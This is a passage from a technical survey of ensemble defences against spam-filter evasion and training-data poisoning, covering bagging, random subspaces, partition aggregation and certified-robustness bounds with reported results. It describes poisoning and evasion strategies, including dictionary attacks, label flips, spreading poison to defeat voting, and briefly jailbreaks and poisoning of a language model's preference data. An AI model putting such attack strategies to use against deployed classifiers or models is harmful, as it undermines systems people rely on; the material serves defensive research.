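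The spammer's knowledge mattered much more than the choice of ensemble. In the worst case, changing fewer than 20 words cut logistic regression's score to 0.08, whether it was used alone or in an ensemble. The spammer with the partly scrambled list needed more than 60 changes to do the same damage, and the one with the random list needed more than 400. In the worst case, every filter let all the spam through after enough changes.

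For the two weaker attacks, Biggio and colleagues reported only ensembles of ten members with 50% samples. Both methods helped logistic regression slightly. They also helped the support vector machine against the random list, but only bagging helped it against the partly scrambled one.

### The results on SpamAssassin

The same study repeated the experiments on SpamAssassin, where the features are the outcomes of the filter's own tests. About half of these tests never fired on this collection, which left 549. SpamAssassin's developers start with weights from a learning algorithm and then adjust them by hand, because they do not trust the learned weights to withstand spammers. The hand-adjusted weights were far more even than any learned ones, with E = 0.601, but slightly less accurate on unaltered mail, scoring 0.0974 compared with 0.0984 for logistic regression and 0.0983 for the support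 vector machine.

Here the ranking of the two ensemble methods reversed. Random subspaces always made the weights more even, raising E from 0.147 for the single support vector machine to as much as 0.434. Under the worst-case attack, random subspace ensembles were almost always more robust than the single classifier, and against attacks with many changes they matched or sometimes beat the hand-set weights. Bagging changed evenness and robustness little.

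Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to nine very informative tests, all connected with SpamAssassin's built-in text classifier. A single learner puts most of its weight on those nine. An ensemble member trained on 30% of the tests gets fewer than three of the nine on average, so it has to use other tests too. A bagged member always has all nine, so it can keep relying on them. The word filters had no small group of dominant features, which may be why random subspaces helped them less.

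In this case, the gain in evenness came with worse performance on unaltered mail. The most even ensemble scored 0.0968, and another random subspace ensemble scored 0.0952, which means the filter misses nearly 5% of spam on average instead of under 2%. Against the weaker attacks, the only significant improvement came from random subspaces with the support vector machine. The hand-set weights also lost their advantage against these attacks, as the single learned classifiers did about as well as they did against the partly scrambled list and better against the random one.

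Biggio and colleagues concluded that both methods can even out the weights as a side effect, and that this often makes a linear classifier harder to evade. Random subspaces seemed better when a few features dominate, and bagging when the weights are already fairly even. They could not clearly explain the effect of the settings. For example, larger feature subsets tended to make the weights more even in the word filters but less even in SpamAssassin. The results also come from one collection of mail with one split into training and test sets, since the five runs repeated only the random draws.

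### These experiments did not measure poisoning

All attacks in the 2010 study changed only test emails, leaving the 20,000 training emails unaltered. The study therefore measured evasion and did not test either method on a poisoned training set.

Later work on even weights also focused on evasion. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, combined both kinds of sampling in an ensemble that averaged 50 linear support vector machines, each trained on 80% of the samples and 50% of the features. The study compared this ensemble with a new learning algorithm, Sec-SVM, under several kinds of evasion. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) examined how evenly a classifier's decision about an app depends on the app's features. In examples from two malware families, the more even the dependence,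 the more features an attacker had to add to evade the classifier.

Security researchers now often use the name "random subspace method" for a procedure that draws feature subsets at test time. As *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) describes it, one trained model classifies many copies of an input, each with different features masked, and the most common answer becomes the output. Applications include protecting language models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Many of these defences come with a proof that the answer stays the same if an attacker changes only a few features of the input. But all the votes come from the same trained model, so a poisoned training set can affect every vote.

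### How many members the poison reaches

In Ho's original random subspace method, the ensemble's members train separately. Every member trains on the planted emails, but uses only some of each email's features, which might limit the harm.

Suppose the poison works through m particular features, such as m words that a spammer wants the filter to associate with legitimate mail. If each member sees a random fraction q of the features, the chance that it sees none of those m is about

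(1 − q)ᵐ.

The formula gives these shares of members that escape:

| Features the poison uses | Members see 50% of features | Members see 10% | Members see 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | practically none | 0.003% | 37% |

With Ho's usual setting of half the features, even poison that uses a single word reaches about half of the members, so an unaffected majority is not guaranteed. Smaller subsets reduce this exposure: with 10% of the features, the poison misses most members as long as it uses no more than six features, and with 1% the limit is 68. But 1% of 20,000 words is 200, and most of a random 200 will not occur in any given email, so the members would often be wrong even without an attack.

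An ensemble member that escapes the poisoned words is still not fully clean, since the planted emails stay in its training set with their labels and only the poisoned words are missing. This does little harm to a filter that counts words, because 101 extra messages among 5,000 barely change the frequency of a word they do not contain. A more sensitive learner might be affected more by a batch of nearly empty emails marked as spam.

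A dictionary attack affects every member, since every word a member uses is likely to be on the attacker's list. Giving each member fewer words does not weaken the attack either. SpamBayes scores each word separately, so a member gives each word it keeps the same poisoned score as the full filter would, and it judges new mail using only these poisoned words.

A flipped label also reaches every classifier in the ensemble. If an attacker relabels a legitimate email as spam, leaving out features cannot remove the error, because it is in the label.

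Exposure can be partial, and in those cases Kolcz and Teo's reasoning could carry over to poisoning. Suppose planted emails cause a linear filter to give one rare word a weight of −10, and the other words in a spam message add up to +6. With w₀ at zero, the total is −4 and the message gets through. In an ensemble where half of the members see the rare word, its average weight is −5. If the other words repeat much of the same evidence, each member might still get +6 from the half of those words it sees. The average score is then +1, and the filter blocks the message. If each member gets only +3, the average is −2 and the attack works. In both cases, a vote among the members would be tied.

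Random subspaces could plausibly help against poison concentrated in a few features, provided the unpoisoned features are redundant. This is an inference from how the method works, using invented numbers, and the 2010 experiments do not test it.

### A stability theorem for features

Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, proved a result for features that parallels the one Soloff and colleagues proved for examples. They define feature instability as the average squared change in a prediction when one feature disappears:

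FI = (1/d) × [(f(x) − f⁻¹(x))² + … + (f(x) − f⁻ᵈ(x))²],

where f⁻ʲ is the predictor trained without feature j. Instance instability is the same quantity with training examples removed instead. When a feature goes, all the examples and labels stay.

For an ensemble with a very large number of members and outputs between −M and M, they showed that

FI ≤ [M² / (d − 1)] × [q / (1 − q)].

This bound holds for any base learner and gets smaller as the feature subsets do. For spam scores between 0 and 1, M is 0.5, half the width of the range. With 20,000 words and ensemble members that each use half of them, the average squared change is at most 0.0000125, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0035.

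Like the theorem for examples, this one bounds only an average, so an attacker could still look for a single word with a large effect. The squared changes for all 20,000 words can add up to 0.25, and one word could account for the whole amount by moving the score by 0.5. Ma and Sun were not writing about attackers and do not claim protection against them. Their theorem covers the loss of one honest feature, but not false values planted in several features at once, inserted emails, or changed labels.

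The theorem also requires far more ensemble members than the spam experiments used. Ma and Sun estimate that a finite ensemble needs at least on the order of d(1 − q)/q members for the guarantee to carry over. For 20,000 words and half-size subsets, that is about 20,000 members, whereas Biggio and colleagues used at most 20. The requirement is much easier to meet for ordinary tabular data with around a hundred features. In random forests, which draw a new subset of features at every split, the bound also worsens rapidly as the trees get deeper.

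### Giving each feature to only one member

Random subsets overlap, so one poisoned feature can reach half of the ensemble. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) removes the overlap with feature partition aggregation, which assigns each feature to exactly one member. An attacker who corrupts one feature can then change at most one vote, however severe the corruption.

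The motivating case is data whose features come from different sources, such as a network of sensors. An attacker who controls one sensor can poison every training example by falsifying that sensor's reading. Defences whose guarantees depend on the number of poisoned examples don't help here, because they typically guarantee protection only when poisoned examples are a small share of the training set, often under 1%.

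The proof is a matter of counting votes. Each corrupted member can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as the number of corrupted features is no more than

r = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. If 21 members split 15 to 6, the gap is nine and r is 4. Four changed votes leave the winner ahead by 11 to 10, and a fifth would reverse the result. For problems with more than two classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd also used a run-off between the top two, which can prove a larger r.

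The guarantee covers false feature values in the training set, in the test input or in both, and a feature corrupted in both places counts once. It therefore does apply to one kind of poisoning, as the 2010 experiments do not. On four data sets, Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the median r over all test inputs, counting wrong predictions as failures. They tuned the ensembles for the largest median r and also reported the accuracy at a lower level of protection:

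| Data | Features | Largest median r | Accuracy | Lower median r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 75.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 96.1% |
| Weather (temperature) | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 85.3% |
| Ames (house prices) | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 84.6% |

A temperature prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the true value, and a house price prediction if it was within 15%. The bounds cover only a few features, but each of those features may be false in every example. On the house prices, raising the median bound from one feature to three lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

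Much of the loss in performance comes from separating features that are useful together. If one member has the size of a house and another has its location, neither can learn that extra space is worth more in some districts. On the two image datasets, taking pixels at regular intervals worked much better than dividing them at random, and raised the share of predictions with a proved bound by up to 15.6 percentage points. It gave no consistent advantage on the other two datasets. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried overlapping subsets, which make finding the best possible bound computationally intractable in general. The results were sometimes slightly better than with a random division but often worse than with a regular one.

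The basic guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change any labels. All the members share the same labels, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that in the worst case a single flipped label could change every vote. The guarantee also doesn't cover inserting emails, the usual way of poisoning a spam filter, because each inserted email adds an entry to every feature.

To defend against flipped labels, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide both the training examples and the features among the members. A false label then affects only one member, and so does an inserted email if each email is assigned to a member independently of the others. However, each member has much less to learn from. With 21 members and 10,000 emails, each would train on about 480 emails and a twenty-first of the words. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a version in which every member keeps all the examples but sees only its own share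 of the labels, and learns from the rest as unlabelled data. A flipped label still affects at most one vote in that version, but an inserted email would again reach every member.

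## The case for keeping most members clean: small samples and separate partitions

A vote can protect a classifier even if poison ruins every member that trains on it, as long as most members train only on clean data. Unlike the argument that bagging evens out influence, this argument does not depend on poisoned examples being outliers or on how the base learner reacts to them. The protection comes from how the designer divides the training data, which limits how many members an attacker can reach.

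### Voting with time slices of network traffic

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) applied a version of this idea to intrusion detectors that learn normal behaviour and so can miss an attack already present in their training traffic. The researchers reasoned that over several weeks a particular attack usually appears only in short bursts. They cut the traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a small detector, or micro-model, on each slice. A burst then poisons only the micro-models for the hours in which it occurred.

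The micro-models then voted on each packet that might go into the training set of a final detector. Cretu and colleagues kept a packet if the share of micro-models that called it abnormal was no higher than a threshold V. The ensemble therefore only cleans the training set, and a single detector judges later traffic. If a fraction P of the micro-models has learned an attack as normal, at most 1 − P can flag it, so the vote removes the attack only if

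1 − P > V.

With 100 micro-models and V = 0.45, the vote can remove an attack that has poisoned up to 54 of them, if all the clean ones flag it. A lower threshold tolerates more poisoned micro-models but discards more legitimate traffic that looks unusual.

Cretu and colleagues tested this on 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts, using 300 hours for the micro-models, 100 for the final detector and 100 for testing. Without cleaning, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets in the test traffic, because its training traffic already contained similar ones. With cleaning it caught all of them, and false alarms stayed below 0.4%. Cleaning also raised the share of attack packets caught by a second detector, Payl, from 0–64% to 61–87%, depending on the host, though its false alarms rose at two of the three hosts. The researchers chose the value of V that gave the best detection,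 so these figures are probably a little optimistic.

Time slices defend well against a burst of near-identical packets, although ordinary bagging dilutes the influence of such a burst least. An attacker can respond by spreading the attack out. When Cretu and colleagues put the same attack packet into every slice and into the final detector's training data, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. At one packet per slice, that takes only about a hundred packets among millions. The researchers proposed that several sites share their models of abnormal traffic, since an attacker would struggle to poison all the sites at once. The other remedy is to have many more members than the attacker has poisoned examples.

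### The chance that a member is clean

Bagging divides the data at random, so the number of clean members follows from a short calculation. Each of a member's k draws misses the r poisoned examples with probability 1 − r/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all of them miss is

P(clean) = (1 − r/n)ᵏ.

When each bootstrap replicate is as large as the training set (k = n), the probability that a member's sample contains none of the r poisoned examples is close to e⁻ʳ. That is about 37% for one poisoned example, 13.5% for two and 0.7% for five. In Breiman's version of bagging, which uses full-size replicates, a single poisoned example therefore contaminates most members, however large the training set is.

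Sub-bagging, in which each member gets far fewer than n examples, changes this completely. For a training set of 10,000 emails, the shares of clean members are:

| Emails per member (k) | 1 poisoned | 10 poisoned | 100 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.005% | practically none |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

If 100 emails, or 1% of the training set, are poisoned, a member trained on k emails drawn at random with replacement has a 0.99ᵏ chance of being clean. For most members to be clean on average, this chance must exceed one half, so k can be at most 68. More generally, k must stay below about 0.69 × n/r, where n is the number of training emails and r is the number poisoned.

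The average share of poison stays at 1%, but when each member trains on 30 emails, many samples contain no poison and a few contain one bad email. Small samples concentrate the poison in a minority of members, and the vote limits that minority's influence.

A clean majority does not guarantee a correct result, because clean members make mistakes too. If 74% of the members are clean and only 65% of those classify a message correctly, they give the correct answer 48% of the votes, and the poisoned members can decide the result. In a small ensemble, whether most members are clean also depends on chance. With 51 members, the probability of a clean majority is only slightly better than even at k = 68, but above 99.9% at k = 30.

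### A certificate for bagging

Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*. It gives each prediction a certified poisoning size, the number of poisoned examples up to which the prediction provably stays the same. Imagine training a member on every possible sample of k examples. Let p₁ be the share of these members that vote for the winning class and p₂ the share that vote for the runner-up. If an attacker alters r existing examples, in any way at all, the winner stays the same as long as

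(1 − r/n)ᵏ > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2.

Apart from a negligible rounding term, the largest such r is

r* = ⌈n × (1 − [1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2]^(1/k)) − 1⌉,

where the outer brackets mean rounding up.

The proof compares the samples that a member could draw before and after the attack. A sample that contains only untouched examples is equally likely in both cases, and the base learner treats it the same way. Only samples with at least one altered example can lead to different votes, and they make up a fraction c = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ of the total. At worst, every member trained on such a sample switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share then falls to p₁ − c and the runner-up's rises to p₂ + c, so the winner stays ahead if c is less than half of the original lead. Inserting or deleting examples also changes the size of the training set, which changes the probability of every sample. Jia,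 Cao and Gong found the worst case for these attacks using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

When the vote is unanimous, p₁ − p₂ is 1 and the condition requires only that a majority of members be clean. With 60,000 training examples and k = 100, a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against up to 414 altered examples. If the attacker can only insert examples, as a spammer does, the limit is 417. With k = n = 60,000, the formula gives a limit of zero.

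Nobody can train a member for every possible sample, so defenders estimate the shares from a few hundred or thousand members. Jia, Cao and Gong replace p₁ with a cautious lower estimate and p₂ with a cautious upper one. With their settings for 10,000 test images and ten classes, if 1,000 members all agree, the lower estimate of p₁ is 0.982, and the 414 drops to 393.

### Zero certified does not mean zero protection

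Jia, Cao and Gong also proved that no larger certificate is possible without assumptions about the base learner. For any number of poisoned examples above r*, some base learner with the same vote shares would make the ensemble change its answer or end in a tie. That learner changes its vote whenever its sample contains an altered example.

Few real learners are so fragile. Changing one email barely affects a filter that counts words across 10,000 emails, so full-size bagging of that filter will easily survive one bad email even though its certified size is zero. A certified size of zero means that the vote counts alone are not enough to prove robustness. It does not show that an attack exists, and it gives no reason to think that bagging with large samples is worse than no bagging.

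### Results on digits and photographs

Jia, Cao and Gong measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly and for which the certified size is at least r, the number of poisoned training images. They did not need to run any attacks, because the theorem converts vote counts on clean data into a guarantee. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, they trained 1,000 neural networks on 100 images each. Certified accuracy with 100 poisoned images was 91.1%. That much poison affects about 15% of members, so an image needs a vote lead of about 31 percentage points to be certified.

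On a smaller task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, bagging with k = 50 had a certified accuracy of 96.95% with 50 of the 13,007 training images poisoned. Two earlier kinds of certified defence, which add random noise to the training process or to the data, had zero certified accuracy at the same level of poisoning.

The photographs in CIFAR-10 are much harder to learn from a few examples, so Jia, Cao and Gong used 500 images per member instead of 30 or 100. With 50,000 training images, samples of that size cannot certify a prediction against more than 69 altered images, even when the vote is unanimous. On both data sets, larger samples gave better accuracy when no images were poisoned but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned images grew.

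Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose considerably when the members reused features from Inception-v3, a network pretrained on a large public image collection. Each member then needed only 100 images. This guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned Inception-v3, since every member relies on it.

### Giving each example to only one member

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replaced random samples with separate partitions. Their method works as follows:

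1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, using a fixed rule called a hash function. For images, they added up the pixel values.
2. Use that number to assign the example to one of M partitions.
3. Train one member on each partition.
4. Take a vote.

An inserted example goes into only one partition, so it can spoil at most one member. The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the owner assigned emails to partitions in turn, one new email at the front would move every later one to a different partition. The training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each partition and fixed the random seed.

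The guarantee comes from the same vote count that Hammoudeh and Lowd later used for features. A prediction cannot change if the total number of insertions and deletions is at most half the winner's lead, rounded down after allowing for ties. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one partition and the new version may enter another. The largest possible certificate is M/2. Unlike the bagging certificate, this one uses no estimates and has no chance of error.

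The theorem also applies when the training set is already poisoned, which matters because a filter's owner rarely knows whether it is. If a prediction has a certified size of 50 and attackers inserted no more than 50 emails, removing those emails would not change the prediction.

Identical attack emails have the same hash, so they all land in one partition and can change only one member's vote. The attacker can get around this by changing a word in each copy. The owner would then need at least 202 members to certify a prediction against the 101 dictionary emails, even if the vote were unanimous. With about 10,000 emails, each member would have to learn from about 50.

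### The price of small samples

How much accuracy this costs depends on how quickly the base learner learns. Levine and Feizi reported these results, where the last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images are still both correct and certified:

| Data | Partitions | Images per member | Accuracy of one member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified size |
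|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, when members are right only half the time, their vote is still right 93% of the time because their errors are scattered over nine wrong digits. Adding partitions therefore increases protection with only a modest loss of accuracy. On the other two data sets, adding partitions made both accuracy and protection worse. An attack of nine images out of 50,000 is very small, and an ordinary network trained on all the data would do far better than 70% on clean photographs. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular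 networks* (2026) describes a similar trade-off with 20% of the training data poisoned, where more partitions reduced the errors the attacker wanted but also lowered overall accuracy.

Partitioning reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can only change labels, because the members can then share all the images and divide only the labels, as in one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's versions. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, that version had 89.0% accuracy and a median certified size of 392 flipped labels.

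*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is close to unavoidable. It conjectures that if a task needs at least m clean examples to learn, a training set of n examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned examples proportional to n/m. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit because it can form n/m members that each have just enough data, and it can tolerate losing nearly half of them. If the conjecture is true, a defender can gain much more from a base learner that needs fewer examples than from a better way of dividing the data.

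Partition certificates also understate how well ensembles resist real attacks. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attack that altered 10% of a language model's preference data succeeded in up to 47% of cases against a single model and in under 3% against a 20-member ensemble. With 20 members, the vote count can never certify robustness to more than ten changed examples.

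### Hash bagging and collective certificates

Partitioning ties the number of members to the sample size, since M partitions of k examples use up the whole training set. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with hash bagging. The method uses several hash functions, each of which splits the full training set of n examples into n/k partitions in a different way, and trains each member on one of these partitions. An inserted example can reach at most one member per hash function. With samples of 5% of the data, one hash function gives 20 members and two give 40, so an inserted example reaches at most one vote in 20 or two in 40. Because these fractions are equal, the extra members add little protection, and Chen and colleagues found roughly equal certificates for the two ensembles.

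Plain bagging does not limit how many samples an example can appear in. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows which examples went into each sample and can choose the ones that appear most often. If 100 members each draw 500 of 50,000 images, an average image appears in one sample, but about three images should appear in seven or more. A few well-chosen images can therefore reach over half of the members. The certificate of Jia, Cao and Gong is much larger for the same sample size because it covers the vote over all possible samples, where every image appears equally often. Anyone using plain bagging should therefore keep the random draws secret and make new ones at each retraining. Hash bagging's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash functions.

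Chen and colleagues' second contribution is about how to measure the damage from poisoning. Earlier certificates treat each test input separately, as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned training set for each one, but a real attacker has to choose a single set to use against all of them.

Suppose five members vote on three messages, and each message is classified correctly by three votes to two. Members 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first message, members 3, 4 and 5 about the second, and members 1, 2 and 4 about the third. A poisoned email that spoils one member could overturn any of these results, so certifying each message separately guarantees nothing. But no member is right about all three messages, so the email can overturn at most two results. A collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one message stays correctly classified.

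To compute such certificates, Chen and colleagues search for the choice of spoiled members that changes the most predictions. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and it quickly becomes too large to solve exactly. They therefore split the test set into blocks, solve each block and add up the losses, which still gives a valid guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with 100 members and 500 images each, the certified accuracies were:

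| Images inserted or deleted | Plain bagging, separate | Hash bagging, separate | Hash bagging, collective in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% |
| 10 | 0% | 45.7% | 48.4% |
| 15 | 0% | 37.9% | 41.0% |
| 20 | 0% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 0% | 23.2% | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from hashing. Collective counting adds about two or three percentage points.

### Adding noise to the samples

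All these certificates treat a member as compromised if its sample contains even one poisoned example. That is too pessimistic when the attacker can change each example only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) handles this case by adding random noise to the examples after sampling them. The framework sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each one moves, whether its label changes, and how far the test input moves. It therefore covers attacks that alter training examples and later alter the test input too.

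An f-divergence is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the two distributions are those of a member's noisy sample with and without the attack. If they are close, no base learner can respond to them very differently, so the vote shares cannot move far. Let s be the number of altered examples in a member's sample, P(s) the probability of that number, and δ(s) a bound on the divergence for a sample with s altered examples. Rose and Oprea showed that the overall divergence is at most

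P(0)δ(0) + P(1)δ(1) + … + P(k)δ(k).

One such measure, total variation, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with nothing in common. If no noise is added and the test input is unchanged, δ(0) is 0 and every other δ is 1. The sum is then 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ, which is the chance that a member is not clean. For altered training examples, the framework then gives the same certificate as Jia, Cao and Gong's. Partitioning is another special case, in which the divergence is at most r/M if the attack reaches r of M partitions.

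With bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ, and alterations that move an example by at most a distance ε,

δ(s) = 2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 1, δ(1) is 0.68, so a member with one altered example is only partly lost. For ε = 2 it is 0.95, and the noise hardly helps. This fits their results on MNIST, where noise of this size certified considerably more poison than plain bagging for ε = 1 but almost the same amount for ε = 2.

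Combining small samples with noise worked much better than noise alone. In telling 1 from 7, with both training and test images altered, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier method that added noise to the full training set had no useful guarantee beyond 0.5% poisoning. Noise makes clean images harder to classify. Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes.

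Rose and Oprea needed thousands of members (10,000 for MNIST), and they do not yet understand well how to balance smaller samples against more noise. Their main framework also assumes that attackers alter existing examples rather than insert new ones. The partition certificate still suits a spam filter better, because a dictionary email is a new example and very different from ordinary mail.

### When partitions hold too little data

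In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe partition-and-vote methods as the most effective way to certify image classifiers against poisoning. They extend the theorem to data whose parts depend on one another, such as networks of linked documents. The proof holds for dependent examples as long as each item's partition does not depend on any other item that an attacker could change.

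The theorem still held, but accuracy fell sharply on Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven subjects. A single classifier was right 79% of the time, but after Gosch and colleagues divided the labels among 80 members, the vote was right only about 40% of the time. With 281 members, each had four labelled papers on average, fewer than one per subject. Dividing the links between papers also failed, because with more than about 50 partitions, each had almost no links.

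Gosch and colleagues make up for each member's small number of labels by letting it add to its own data. A member trains on its few labels, predicts labels for other papers and then trains again on its most confident predictions. It can fill in missing links in a similar way. A poisoned label may lead a member to produce many more wrong labels, but they affect only that member's vote. They report much larger certificates with good clean accuracy on several data sets.

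### Whether to divide the data at all

Partition certificates assume that one flipped label is enough to reverse a member's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculated how many flips each member could withstand. They did this mainly for extremely wide neural networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method that compares each input with the training examples. From these numbers, they computed the fewest flips an attacker would need to overturn the ensemble's vote.

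The results weaken the case for many small members. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 10 partitions was certified against a median of 219 flipped labels, compared with 173 for one with 1,000 partitions. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200. These ensembles used strongly regularised base learners, whose training discourages them from fitting individual examples closely. With very little regularisation, more partitions did help. Dividing the data seems to make an ensemble more robust when a few bad labels can easily sway its base learners, but less robust when the learners already resist such labels.

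Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single classifiers trained on all the data, although the vote-counting formula always gives a single classifier a certified size of zero. On CIFAR-10, they could certify some predictions of one such classifier against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while no prediction of Levine and Feizi's ensemble had a certified size above 500. In several comparisons, the single classifier had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble built from the same base learner. In the version they used on CIFAR-10, every training example has the same coefficient whatever its label, which is close to the equal influence that advocates of bagging wanted.

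These certificates are exact only in the limit of infinitely wide networks, and they cover only flipped labels, not inserted emails full of dictionary words. Against such insertions, the guarantees that work with any base learner still depend on keeping most members clean.

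## How much protection has been measured?

A certificate puts a lower limit on an ensemble's protection without the need to run an attack. To learn how much an ensemble helps in practice, researchers add bad examples to a training set and compare the ensemble with a single classifier of the same kind. Such a test covers only the attack they tried. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong note that attacks adapted to a defence often break defences supported only by experiments. Their examples include work by Barreno and colleagues and by Cretu and colleagues. It therefore matters whether the bad examples were random mistakes or a deliberate attack, and whether the attacker knew about the ensemble.

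### Bagging a spam filter and a web intrusion detector

Biggio and colleagues used deliberate poisoning in their 2011 study. In the abstract, they call their results preliminary and bagging "a very promising defence strategy". They do not report error rates, poison fractions or ensemble sizes there, or say how weighted bagging compared with plain bagging or whether the attacker knew about either.

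The abstract does not name the spam filter or the intrusion detector, but the reference list contains clues. Biggio and colleagues cite the dictionary attack on SpamBayes and an article by Robinson on the kind of word scoring SpamBayes uses. They also cite HMM-Web, which Corona and Giacinto had built with a colleague to detect attacks on web applications.

A good result for plain bagging would be a little surprising if the spam filter was SpamBayes, because resampling hardly changes SpamBayes's word scores under a dictionary attack. Weighted bagging could do better if it sampled the attack emails less often.

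Later researchers have sometimes overstated what the study shows. Chen and colleagues list it among works that show bagging's "certified robustness", alongside the proofs for random samples and separate partitions. The study's abstract describes an experiment on two systems, which cannot certify that no other attack would work.

Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues raise a different objection in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning* (2019). They say the 2011 study assumes that every poisoned example has a large effect on training, whereas an attacker often plants just a few examples to get one particular thing past the detector. The focused attack on SpamBayes was one such attack. Apruzzese and colleagues still accept, citing the 2011 study, that ensembles can be effective against poisoning.

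### Support vector machines trained on wrong labels

Much of the numerical evidence comes from studies of accidental errors in training data. In *A Robust Ensemble Approach to Learn From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Claesen, De Smet and colleagues (2014) studied problems with a short list of known positives and a much larger set of unlabelled examples. In intrusion detection, one application they mention, an analyst might have a few confirmed attacks and a great deal of unchecked traffic. A common approach is to treat all the unlabelled examples as negative and accept that some of those labels are wrong. Claesen and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in the list of positives.

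They compared three classifiers:

- A single support vector machine, with separate penalties for errors on positives and on unlabelled examples.
- Partial bagging, a method by Mordelet and Vert, in which 50 such machines each train on all the positives and a random sample of the pile.
- Full bagging, their own method, in which 50 machines each train on random samples of both the positives and the pile.

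Claesen and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels at random, depending on the data set, so nobody chose the errors to do harm or to defeat an ensemble. They scored each classifier by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are positive, and recall is the share of real positives that the classifier flags. The area summarises both over all possible cut-offs, with 100% as a perfect score. These are some of the results, as 95% confidence intervals for the average of 20 repetitions:

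| Task and share of wrong labels | Single, no wrong labels | Single, wrong labels | Partial bagging, wrong labels | Full bagging, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records, 30% | 98.4–98.8 | 62.5–80.2 | 91.1–96.7 | 96.2–97.6 |
| Handwritten 0 against other digits, 10% | 96.9–97.5 | 59.9–64.1 | 72.8–81.1 | 91.4–93.4 |
| Handwritten 7 against other digits, 10% | 92.2–92.9 | 58.7–61.6 | 69.9–77.3 | 87.9–90.2 |
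| Forest cover types, 30% | 77.1–78.3 | 58.1–61.8 | 61.2–64.2 | 60.4–65.7 |
| IJCNN 2001 competition data, 10% | 85.3–87.4 | 69.8–73.4 | 67.4–70.4 | 72.0–75.2 |

Some of these gains are very large. On the digit 7, the single machine lost more than 30 points to the wrong labels, while full bagging lost only about four. On the last two tasks, full bagging lost 10 to 15 points and finished only slightly ahead of the single machine. Claesen and colleagues repeated the forest cover test 100 times and got intervals of 59.0–60.5 for the single machine and 63.8–65.8 for full bagging, so the gain is real but small.

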